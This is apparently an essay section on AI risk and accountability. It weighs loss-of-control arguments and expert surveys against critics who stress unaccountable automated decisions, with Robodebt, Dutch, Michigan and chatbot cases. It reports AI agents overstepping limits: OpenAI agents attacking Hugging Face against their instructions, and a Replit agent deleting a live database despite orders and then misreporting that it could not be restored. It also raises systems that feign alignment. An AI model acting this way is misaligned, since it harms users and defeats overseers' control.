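Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. The Korea Times reports that they found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. They called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Both assessments were made before the worst events of 2026 appeared in the research literature, and neither shows whether future systems will be safe or dangerous.

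Governments then face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. Some precautions avoid most of that dilemma because they are cheap and would be useful even if superintelligence were fifty years away. For example, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automatic circuit breakers that would cut off AI systems when they interact too fast for people to follow, much as exchanges suspend trading in a crash.

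### How likely do experts think it is?

More than a fringe of AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously, though surveys of their views can't prove the danger is real. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That probability is low, but it is far more risk than anyone would accept from a new aircraft.

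The survey's exact numbers deserve little weight. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, even though an outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined. The forecasts of dates were also inconsistent. Respondents gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation at 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, most of that 69-year gap must come from the wording.

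In a 2025 survey of 111 experts, Severin Field tried to find out why they disagree. They fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas.

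Some sceptics haven't read the argument, but that may not be why they are sceptical. People who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the survey can't show that learning about them made anyone worried. It does suggest that a sceptical majority in a poll of AI researchers would be weak evidence against the argument, because many of the sceptics would be rejecting something they had never examined.

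### Could AI cause human extinction?

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked how an AI system could physically kill everyone, without giving percentages. Their study considered nuclear weapons, biotechnology and deliberate changes to the atmosphere, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, which cites a report in *Nature*. They concluded that nuclear weapons could not feasibly cause complete extinction in the scenarios they examined, but they could not rule out extinction by the other two means.

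In any of these cases, the system would need time and a considerable ability to act in the physical world. People might notice what it was doing and stop it before the damage became irreversible. Because the system would have to act physically, governments also have something definite to watch, such as who is ordering dangerous biological materials.

Michael Vermeer, who studies science and technology policy at RAND, thinks that some predictions of extinction rest on so many untestable assumptions that the debate risks becoming a matter of faith. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, including Hubinger's. It is a weaker objection to the fear of losing control, because people could survive comfortably and still have no say in the decisions that shape their future.

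An AI system that operated worldwide would need data centres, networks, factories, robots and electricity, but this dependence protects people only if they are willing to cut them off. Gruetzemacher suggests that governments plan to do so in an emergency. The most severe response would be to shut down power and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He wants governments to secure food, medicines and backup power beforehand, because officials who expect a blackout to kill thousands of hospital patients may hesitate until it is too late.

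## Why do critics say the immediate danger is delegation without accountability?

Many critics of the superintelligence debate think it should start with how AI is already used. They worry that companies and public bodies let AI systems make decisions about people, and that nobody answers for those decisions.

Suppose an insurer buys software to decide storm damage claims, and the software rejects a widow's claim for her roof. It can't explain its decision to her, feel ashamed or pay a fine. The adviser who answers the phone didn't make the decision and can't change it. The adviser's manager and the software's supplier blame each other. The widow can appeal, but the same software reviews the appeal.

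The insurer could switch the software off today, so it hasn't lost control in the sense that worries Yudkowsky. It keeps using the software because the refusals save money and the complaints never reach anyone who could act on them. The same problem can arise even when the software isn't clever.

The critics' argument has an advantage over the argument about superintelligence because it doesn't depend on what a future system would want or whether it could beat people in a conflict. Anyone can check today whether an institution has delegated a decision, whether somebody will explain it, and whether the person it affects can get it changed.

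Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University, thinks the real risk is that people will give up responsibility by treating AI as if it made decisions by itself. In her summary of her book *The AI Paradox* (2026), she writes that "Delegating authority without accountability is not progress." James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, writes about people who already live with such systems. His examples in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) include Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices plan their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and asylum seekers whose voices and expressions border agencies analyse with AI.

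*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that investigates automated decisions. After Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face, Meghan Houser's *The Other AIs* (2026) accused AI companies of using talk of superintelligence to dodge responsibility for what they do now.

Between them, these writers make three claims: superintelligence is improbable, talk of it benefits AI companies, and people are already losing the ability to hold anyone responsible. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader could accept the third while rejecting the first two.

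### Is superintelligence a fantasy?

Dignum goes furthest. According to Tarnoff (2026), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, a review for The Nation, she compares expecting AI to match or surpass human intelligence to expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs because they keep getting better at flying.

The comparison counts against the idea that AI will become human, but much less against the fear of losing control, which depends on what a system can do and not on whether it resembles a person. Aeroplanes, for example, fly faster than any bird without sharing a bird's biology.

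Her second argument, made on a Carnegie Council podcast in July 2026, is that two people working together are more intelligent than either alone, so a society that cooperates well is already a superintelligence. This sets the bar for superintelligence as high as Tegmark did, but AI systems can also work in groups, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Dignum also argues that people control AI because they build it. On the podcast she contrasted AI with the weather, which people can forecast but can't change. Tarnoff rightly objects that people can make something they neither understand nor control, such as a language model. Similarly, a town that builds a weak dam is responsible for the resulting flood but can't control where the water goes. Tarnoff says he doesn't worry about AI killing everyone, but he would still confine it to certain areas of life.

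The other critics make the more modest claim that nobody should treat superintelligence as inevitable. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object that people who assume superintelligence is coming stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only how to align it. That is a fair criticism of executives who talk as if they had no choice, but it doesn't fit the people who are most afraid of superintelligence. Loi and colleagues cite Yudkowsky as an example of pessimistic determinism, but the article they cite calls for shutting AI development down, which would make no sense if he thought it unstoppable.

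O'Sullivan points out that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-20th century, and the predicted date has kept moving back. This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates. It is weaker evidence against the latest forecasts, because they rest partly on measurements of what AI systems can do, and earlier forecasters had no similar measurements.

Loi and colleagues have a stronger argument about numbers. Expert estimates of the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened are personal judgments, not frequencies observed over many trials. Some philosophers then multiply such a guess by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. But the case for caution doesn't depend on counting future generations, because a 5% chance of disaster within the lives of eight billion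 people would be alarming on its own. And if nobody can calculate the chance, it could be higher than the experts guess.

### Who gains from the warnings?

O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn about AI while racing to build it present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it. This helps them raise money, because a company that claims to be building humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook ordinary losses. It also helps them resist outside control.

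His best evidence comes from OpenAI. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company tried to dismiss Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and the directors who had opposed him were leaving. The episode suggests that a company's internal safeguards may fail when they threaten its investors, which is a strong argument for accountability to somebody outside the company, though it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

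Loi and colleagues add that warnings about the distant future cost companies nothing, because profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. They also note that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good), has directed $336 million to AI safety research. One of its fellowships placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI. Houser suspects that even a slowdown might suit some companies by giving them more time to raise revenue before they sell shares to the public.

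The danger could be real even if all of this is true. A company's commercial interest is a reason to discount its unsupported claims, but not the evidence from people with nothing to sell. Turing and Wiener had no shares in an AI company, and Hugging Face discovered the July attack through its own monitoring. Houser herself accepts that many believers are sincere and that the attack demonstrated a dangerous technology.

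Commercial motives can also push the other way. A company that sells software that sorts job applications does better if its customers see AI as a dependable tool.

One of O'Sullivan's examples fits his theory badly. He complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI reserved its strictest duties for very large models and future systems. Those duties fell on the companies whose talk of catastrophe was supposed to protect them. O'Sullivan could reply that rich companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, which does happen. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so any protection the companies hoped to get from it was brief.

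The argument from interest is more useful for explaining who gets heard. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Prospect that she was dismayed by "how expertise is being constructed" in the news about AI. People who work in the industry get an uncritical hearing whether they promise great benefits or predict disaster, while critics get little attention. She recommends consulting many more kinds of expert, which would improve the debate even if the industry's warnings turned out to be right.

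### When nobody seems to have been in control

The most important of the three claims is that people are already losing the ability to hold anyone responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias proposed an explanation of how this happens.

He began with the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. For ordinary products, he wrote, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the operating manual. A man who burns his house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

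Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and that any machine that learns by trial and error will make some errors. Matthias argued that nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve the blame, and he called this a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or find new ways to assign responsibility.

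Unlike the lift, most of today's language models learn mainly before customers use them. But their developers still can't predict what the models will do in every new situation, so a company can make much the same excuse.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had very little control. In a collision, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force and protects the driver. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation and drawing attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

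One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. While trying to clear a blocked pipe, maintenance workers accidentally cut off a flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the core, and the available readings were misleading. The operators concluded there was too much water and turned off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

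Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made mistakes, but they were working in a control room that other people had designed. The plant's managers had also known about the blockages for weeks and kept the reactor running, and workers had orders to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

Elish saw the same danger in self-driving cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. The safety driver's job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

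These cases suggest that a human signature isn't enough to make an automated decision accountable. An insurance clerk who has to approve 400 refusals a day has about a minute for each. That is too little time to investigate, so she will probably come to accept whatever the software recommends. Her approval gives the insurer someone to blame, but it doesn't make the widow any more likely to get her roof repaired.

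### When the decision has no owner

The economist Dan Davies thinks large organisations routinely arrange things so that there is nobody to blame. He calls such an arrangement an accountability sink. He told Salon in *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025) that it produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner".

New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024) recounts his most extreme example. In 1999 the Dutch airline KLM discovered that 440 pet squirrels had travelled on one of its flights without the right paperwork, and airport staff killed them. The staff were following a process, and presumably few of them would have killed healthy animals over a missing form if the choice had been theirs.

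Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes two principles from Davies's book, *The Unaccountability Machine*. The first is that an accountability sink has to stop the people a decision affects from influencing how the system works. The second, which Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, is that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. The adviser on the insurer's phone line can't change the refusal, so punishing her would achieve nothing. The director who bought the software, and who could change the refusal, never hears from the widow.

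Accountability can be lost even when no computer is involved. A forum post, *Accountability sinks*, describes a couple who agree to wash the dishes in alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it isn't their turn. A Working Library observes that companies and governments were good at building accountability sinks long before AI, and that delegating a decision to an algorithm is just a convenient new way to build one.

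That weakens the case for treating delegation without accountability as a problem of AI in particular, but AI may make it worse. When staff apply a rule, one of them may quietly make an exception or call a supervisor with a concern. Software can apply the same rule thousands of times a night with nobody present to object.

Houser takes Davies's idea further and calls superintelligence "the ultimate accountability sink". She argues that talk about what AI might decide to do displaces talk about what its makers are choosing to do with it. She thinks OpenAI presented the Hugging Face attack as the discovery of a mysterious creature, when it should have admitted that it had made a weapon and committed a crime with it.

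Houser is right that OpenAI made the choices that mattered most, including switching off safeguards. But she also asks why the company aimed the weapon, and OpenAI didn't aim its agents at Hugging Face. Their instructions ruled the attack out. A company can be fully responsible for a system that disobeyed it, just as a dog's owner is responsible when the dog ignores a command and bites someone. The talk of rogue agents didn't make the question of responsibility disappear, either. California sued OpenAI seven weeks after Houser's essay.

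### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers deny that learning machines leave a responsibility gap. They argue that people who design or use a machine they can't fully predict are responsible for taking that risk. Although the lift's manufacturer didn't choose to strand the executive, it chose to sell a lift that would sometimes strand people, and the building's owner chose to install it. *Responsibility gaps*, a course note on the ethics of AI, applies this argument to an army commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. He doesn't pick its targets, but he knows that it might commit a war crime, and he could have left it behind.

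Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but says that this is a different matter and that there may be no safer kind to sell. He also dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular one will. But responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. A manufacturer that knows how often its lifts go wrong knows enough to decide whether to sell them and whether to set money aside for the people they inconvenience.

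Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its makers set it to avoid missing cancers, so it will sometimes tell healthy people that they are ill. He thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer, who did his best. He may be right, but the clinic is to blame if it neither warns its patients about false alarms nor arranges a second test for anyone with a positive result.

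Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The law can require somebody to pay for harm without proof that they did anything wrong. In many countries, a person whose tiger escapes has to compensate the victims however carefully he built the cage. A legislature could apply the same rule to companies that use AI, so that victims would receive compensation even where nobody deserved blame.

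So the reply refutes the claim that nobody *could* fairly answer for a learning machine, but leaves open whether anyone will. The designer, the supplier of the data, the insurer and the clerk may each have contributed a little, and each can blame the others. The widow may also be compensated but get no explanation, if nobody at the insurer understands why the software refused her. These are failures of institutions, and philosophers can't repair them by proving that somebody ought to be responsible. Matthias himself seems to have moved towards this view. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

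### Can accountability prevent a catastrophe?

Most accountability comes after harm has occurred. A victim traces the harm to a decision and demands an answer, and a court or regulator penalizes the person responsible. This works only if the harm leaves evidence and the victims and the court survive it, so it could not work after human extinction. Even after a milder disaster, people might know exactly which company had released a system and still be unable to regain control of it.

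Loi and colleagues fairly describe the objection of people who fear superintelligence, who think it has to be prevented because nobody could react fast enough once it arrived.

The critics' best answer is that accountability also changes what people do before any harm occurs. If companies had to answer for the harm their present systems cause, they would take fewer risks with advanced ones. The people on call at OpenAI who let the June test continue might well have stopped it if they had expected the company to pay heavily for any damage.

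This kind of deterrence has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. Once the damage exceeds that amount, the larger the disaster, the smaller the share its owners bear. Suppose a company worth $200 billion runs a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but bankruptcy caps the company's loss at $200 billion, so the expected cost to its owners is only $2 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the risk would prevent five times its cost in expected damage, but the owners would lose money by paying for it.

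Regulators can reduce this problem by punishing near misses and failures of care before a disaster, and by making executives personally liable. This approach depends on warnings, and the July attack shows that some dangerous behaviour does produce them. But regulators would have nothing to punish before a disaster if a system seemed aligned and behaved well only until it could win.

Loi and colleagues offer a less direct answer. They argue that violations of rights can weaken democracy, and that a weakened democracy may be unable to coordinate against any large threat, including a dangerous AI. They want decisions made today to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". That hope is sensible because a government that can't make an insurer explain a refusal is unlikely to manage a superintelligence. But they acknowledge that parts of their argument need empirical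 research. Every step from rights violations to catastrophe is uncertain, so the argument is open to the same charge of speculation that they bring against others.

O'Sullivan would introduce some accountability before harm occurs. He suggests that developers could be required to show that a system is safe before deploying it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. He stresses that neither measure depends on whether superintelligence ever arrives. Both would cover the systems that worry Yudkowsky as well as those that worry O'Sullivan.

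However, a rule about deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing, so the rule would have to cover training and testing as well. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a demonstration of safety. They could check software that assesses storm damage by comparing a few thousand of its decisions with those of experienced assessors. But nobody yet knows how to demonstrate the safety of a system much more capable than its examiners, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to refuse permission to build it.

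## What harm has delegation without accountability already done?

Governments have treated real people much as the imaginary insurer treated the widow. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used it to demand money, without a proper legal basis, from hundreds of thousands of people who had claimed benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel officials to testify, established much of who had known what.

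### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the scheme spread the income in those records evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. If the average was higher, the person appeared to have received too much.

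Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight in a shop for half the year, then loses her job. She earns nothing for the other half and claims benefits, and she reports all of this truthfully. Averaging gives her an income, in every fortnight of the year, of

$$\frac{13\times 1{,}000+13\times 0}{26}=500$$

Real benefit rates were complicated, so suppose that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. While she is out of work she is entitled to the full amount. But if she had been earning A$500, her benefit would have been A$200 lower. Over the 13 fortnights of her claim, this creates a debt of

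$$13\times 0.5\times(500-100)=2{,}600$$

She receives a demand for A$2,600, although nobody ever overpaid her.

The same calculation would be correct for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight. An expert who advised the royal commission wrote on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that many people on benefits don't have such steady earnings. The method was especially likely to misjudge students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. So it worked worst for people who moved in and out of work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

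Officials had rarely used averaging before, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. Robodebt used it on a huge scale and left recipients to prove it wrong. A Senate committee noted in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* that the department had largely left the checking to recipients. Some of the supposed debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. A recipient might therefore need payslips from a café job that ended five years earlier.

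The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. (The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The court's figure covers only people with debts based on averaging.)

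People told the court about financial hardship, anxiety and the shame of being branded "welfare cheats". The royal commission also knew of people with alleged debts who had died by suicide, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### Five years of warnings

Officials had reasons not to start the scheme, which the summary by the Attorney-General's Department sets out. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared averaged debts with ones its staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% of them differed. Some of those differences may have been small, but the agency should not have sent out bills based on a method that disagreed with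 its own staff's calculations so often.

The proposal that went to Cabinet ministers in March 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging, and it said that how the department assessed income would not change. In a pilot in May and June, about 60% of recipients didn't respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from going forward.

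Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor and others in early 2016. A year later she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The royal commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. While Campbell was away that January, her stand-in had asked for legal advice about averaging. The commission concluded that Campbell told staff to stop working on the request because she worried that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. Officials in both departments later deceived the Ombudsman's office.

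By then newspapers were reporting many complaints. The department answered that about 80% of its first letters had ended in a debt, and critics took this to mean that 20% were wrong. Both readings were too generous to the department, because it could create a debt by averaging if people didn't supply their payslips, so some of the 80% came from the disputed method.

The minister responsible, Alan Tudge, also used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

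This is close to what Davies means by an accountability sink. The recipients could complain, but their complaints didn't reach anyone willing to change the method. Taylor understood the problem but had no power to fix it, and her superiors, who did, avoided finding out about it.

### Who answered for Robodebt

In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement in which the government promised to cancel the debts, refund the A$751 million and pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs. After A$8.4 million in court-approved costs, the further payment came to about A$260 for each of the 394,000 people eligible for a share. The judge thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

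The royal commission had much more evidence, and two years later it judged several officials more harshly. It found, for example, that Mark Withnell, a manager in the Department of Human Services, had deliberately misled Cabinet. Lawyers for the victims used evidence the commission had uncovered to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Victims who had received a few hundred dollars got a better offer only because the commission had forced officials to hand over their emails.

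The consequences for individuals were slower and lighter. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a senior official there, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission didn't refer either of them to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence. Their key admissions to its investigators can't be used in a criminal trial.

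Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, was the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. The royal commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry about the law, and it rejected part of his evidence as untrue. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption body cleared him of corruption and attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026) welcomed the outcome as a rejection of key findings against him in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*.

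A minister can be careless without being corrupt, so clearing him of corruption doesn't settle whether he did his job properly. But eleven years after the scheme began, two official bodies still disagreed about how to divide responsibility between the minister and his advisers.

### Similar failures in the Netherlands and Michigan

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It could reclaim a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the December 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry, concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

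Software was only part of the cause. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's system for automatically selecting risky applications used Dutch citizenship as one indicator, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million. So the system helped decide whom to investigate, and it discriminated in doing so. But the ruinous repayments came from a harsh reading of the law that officials applied and judges upheld until 2019.

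Michigan gave a computer more of the decision in October 2013, when it introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. Officials later reviewed 22,427 cases in which the system had found fraud without any human involvement, and 93% of the findings were wrong. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take it from people's wages and tax refunds. According to the claimants who sued, one of the system's methods was to spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million in damages.

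These were simple systems. The Dutch one learned from past cases, but Robodebt's central calculation was basic division. The critics' point is that an institution can do enormous damage with unintelligent software if it acts on the output and ignores the people who object.

The simplicity of averaging also helped the victims, because anyone with a year of payslips could show by hand what was wrong with it. If a neural network had produced the same debts from hundreds of details about each person, the victims would have found the mistake much harder to explain, even to a sympathetic judge.

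### What language models have changed

Robodebt sent out wrong numbers. A language model can produce a wrong legal brief or policy report that looks like a competent professional wrote it, so people are tempted not to check it.

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Despite the publicity, the practice continued. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with an £89 million claim in which 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. By the end of that year the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of such cases from around the world. Two American federal judges also admitted in October 2025 that their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained serious errors. The judges had withdrawn the orders.

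Accountability works fairly well in court. A named lawyer is responsible for the filing, the opponent has good reason to check the citations, and a judge can punish the lawyer the same month. But most decisions about benefits or insurance have no opponent reading the file.

Companies have also tried to avoid responsibility for what their software does. In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in February 2024 ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling is a good precedent for customers, but it came from a small-claims tribunal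 and doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt also spent more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars, and many people would have given up.

Families of elderly patients sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the program's estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the program only guides the people who make those decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract go ahead and dismissed most of the others, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

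The families say that only about 0.2% of patients who were refused care appealed, and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure isn't an error rate for all refusals. But if both figures are right, about 998 of every 1,000 patients refused care never appealed, and nobody knows how many of them would have won.

Governments are using language models as well. The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report, delivered in 2025, that was meant to reassure the public about the automated system that penalises jobseekers. An academic noticed that some of the report's references didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the court case that had ended Robodebt. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model, corrected the report and repaid part of the fee. The department said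 that the recommendations were unaffected, but the report had relied on a language model's output that nobody had properly checked.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) retells a CNN investigation of a more dangerous case. An American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the report falsely claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials looked into the report and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war, though this judgment deserves caution because it comes from one unnamed person. The mistake did not require a superintelligence or an AI system with its own aims.

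Agents can also act directly, without first writing a report. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a businessman's live database after he told it to make no more changes. It then wrongly told him the data could not be restored. He recovered the data himself, and Replit's chief executive apologised and added safeguards. Unlike Robodebt's victims, he noticed the mistake at once, had a backup, and saw the person in charge take responsibility within days.

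### Does it help to put a person in charge?

Many laws and policies respond to such failures by requiring a person to review what the software recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 of these policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He found that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. They often accept wrong recommendations, and when they overrule the software, they are often wrong to do so. Green argues that the policies can therefore make matters worse by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame to whoever had to approve its decisions.

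Robodebt supports his view. In its first year, staff processed the cases by hand, because the online system didn't start until July 2016. After the scandal broke, Tudge brought back a manual step before any debt was calculated by averaging. Neither arrangement solved the problem, because the reviewers applied the same faulty method and so repeated its errors.

Reviewers may also have too little time to check each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another American insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a program that flagged them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and described the process as a routine check on inexpensive tests, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's file.

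Sometimes the reviewer isn't allowed to correct the software at all. Australia uses a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much help elderly people receive at home. The assessor can't change the result, even if she can see that a man is unable to climb his stairs. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, which found that the tool often underestimates what people need.

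Human review can still be useful. The officials who looked into the report on the Chinese ship may have prevented a disaster, and patients who get a person to reconsider a refusal seem to do well. In both cases the reviewers had a reason to doubt the first answer and the authority to reverse it. Green would require agencies, before they start using a system, to show evidence that reviewers can catch its mistakes. That requirement is reasonable, and the test would be fairly easy to run. An agency could slip a few hundred cases with known errors into its reviewers' work and count how many they correct.

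### When people lose the skill to check

Reviewers also need to keep their skills, and using AI may make that harder. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

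This is the drop of about 6% that Bengio and colleagues cite. It is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the doctors' earlier detection rate. The result is more worrying because the 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Beginners who learn with AI from the start might never acquire the skill.

But the study was observational, with no random assignment and no comparison group of clinics that went without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have been healthier in the second period, or the doctors may have been busier. Detection *with* AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the original rate, which suggests that something other than lost skill may have contributed to the drop. The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The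 study is a good reason to run a randomised trial and to have doctors practise without AI, but it doesn't prove that AI made them worse.

### Scale, reversal and remedy

A clerk who miscalculates a benefit harms one family, and another clerk may well get the same calculation right. Robodebt applied one mistake to hundreds of thousands of people. This also made the mistake easier to prove, because the victims could sue together over a single method. The Federal Court noted that they probably could not have sued at all if their lawyers hadn't agreed to charge a fee only if the case succeeded.

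Financial losses are easier to reverse than most others. By the time of the 2021 settlement, the Australian government had already refunded A$707.9 million of the A$751 million it had taken, but it could not undo the years of anxiety or bring back the people who had died. An elderly patient who goes without care because of a wrong refusal may die before the appeal.

The rules have been even slower to change. In 2023 the royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It wanted people to have a clear way to get such decisions reviewed, experts to be able to examine the algorithms, and an independent body to audit them. More than three years later, the government had held a consultation but had given no date for a draft. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill to require agencies to tell people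 when a decision was automated and explain the basis for it. Parliament was still considering the bill in November.

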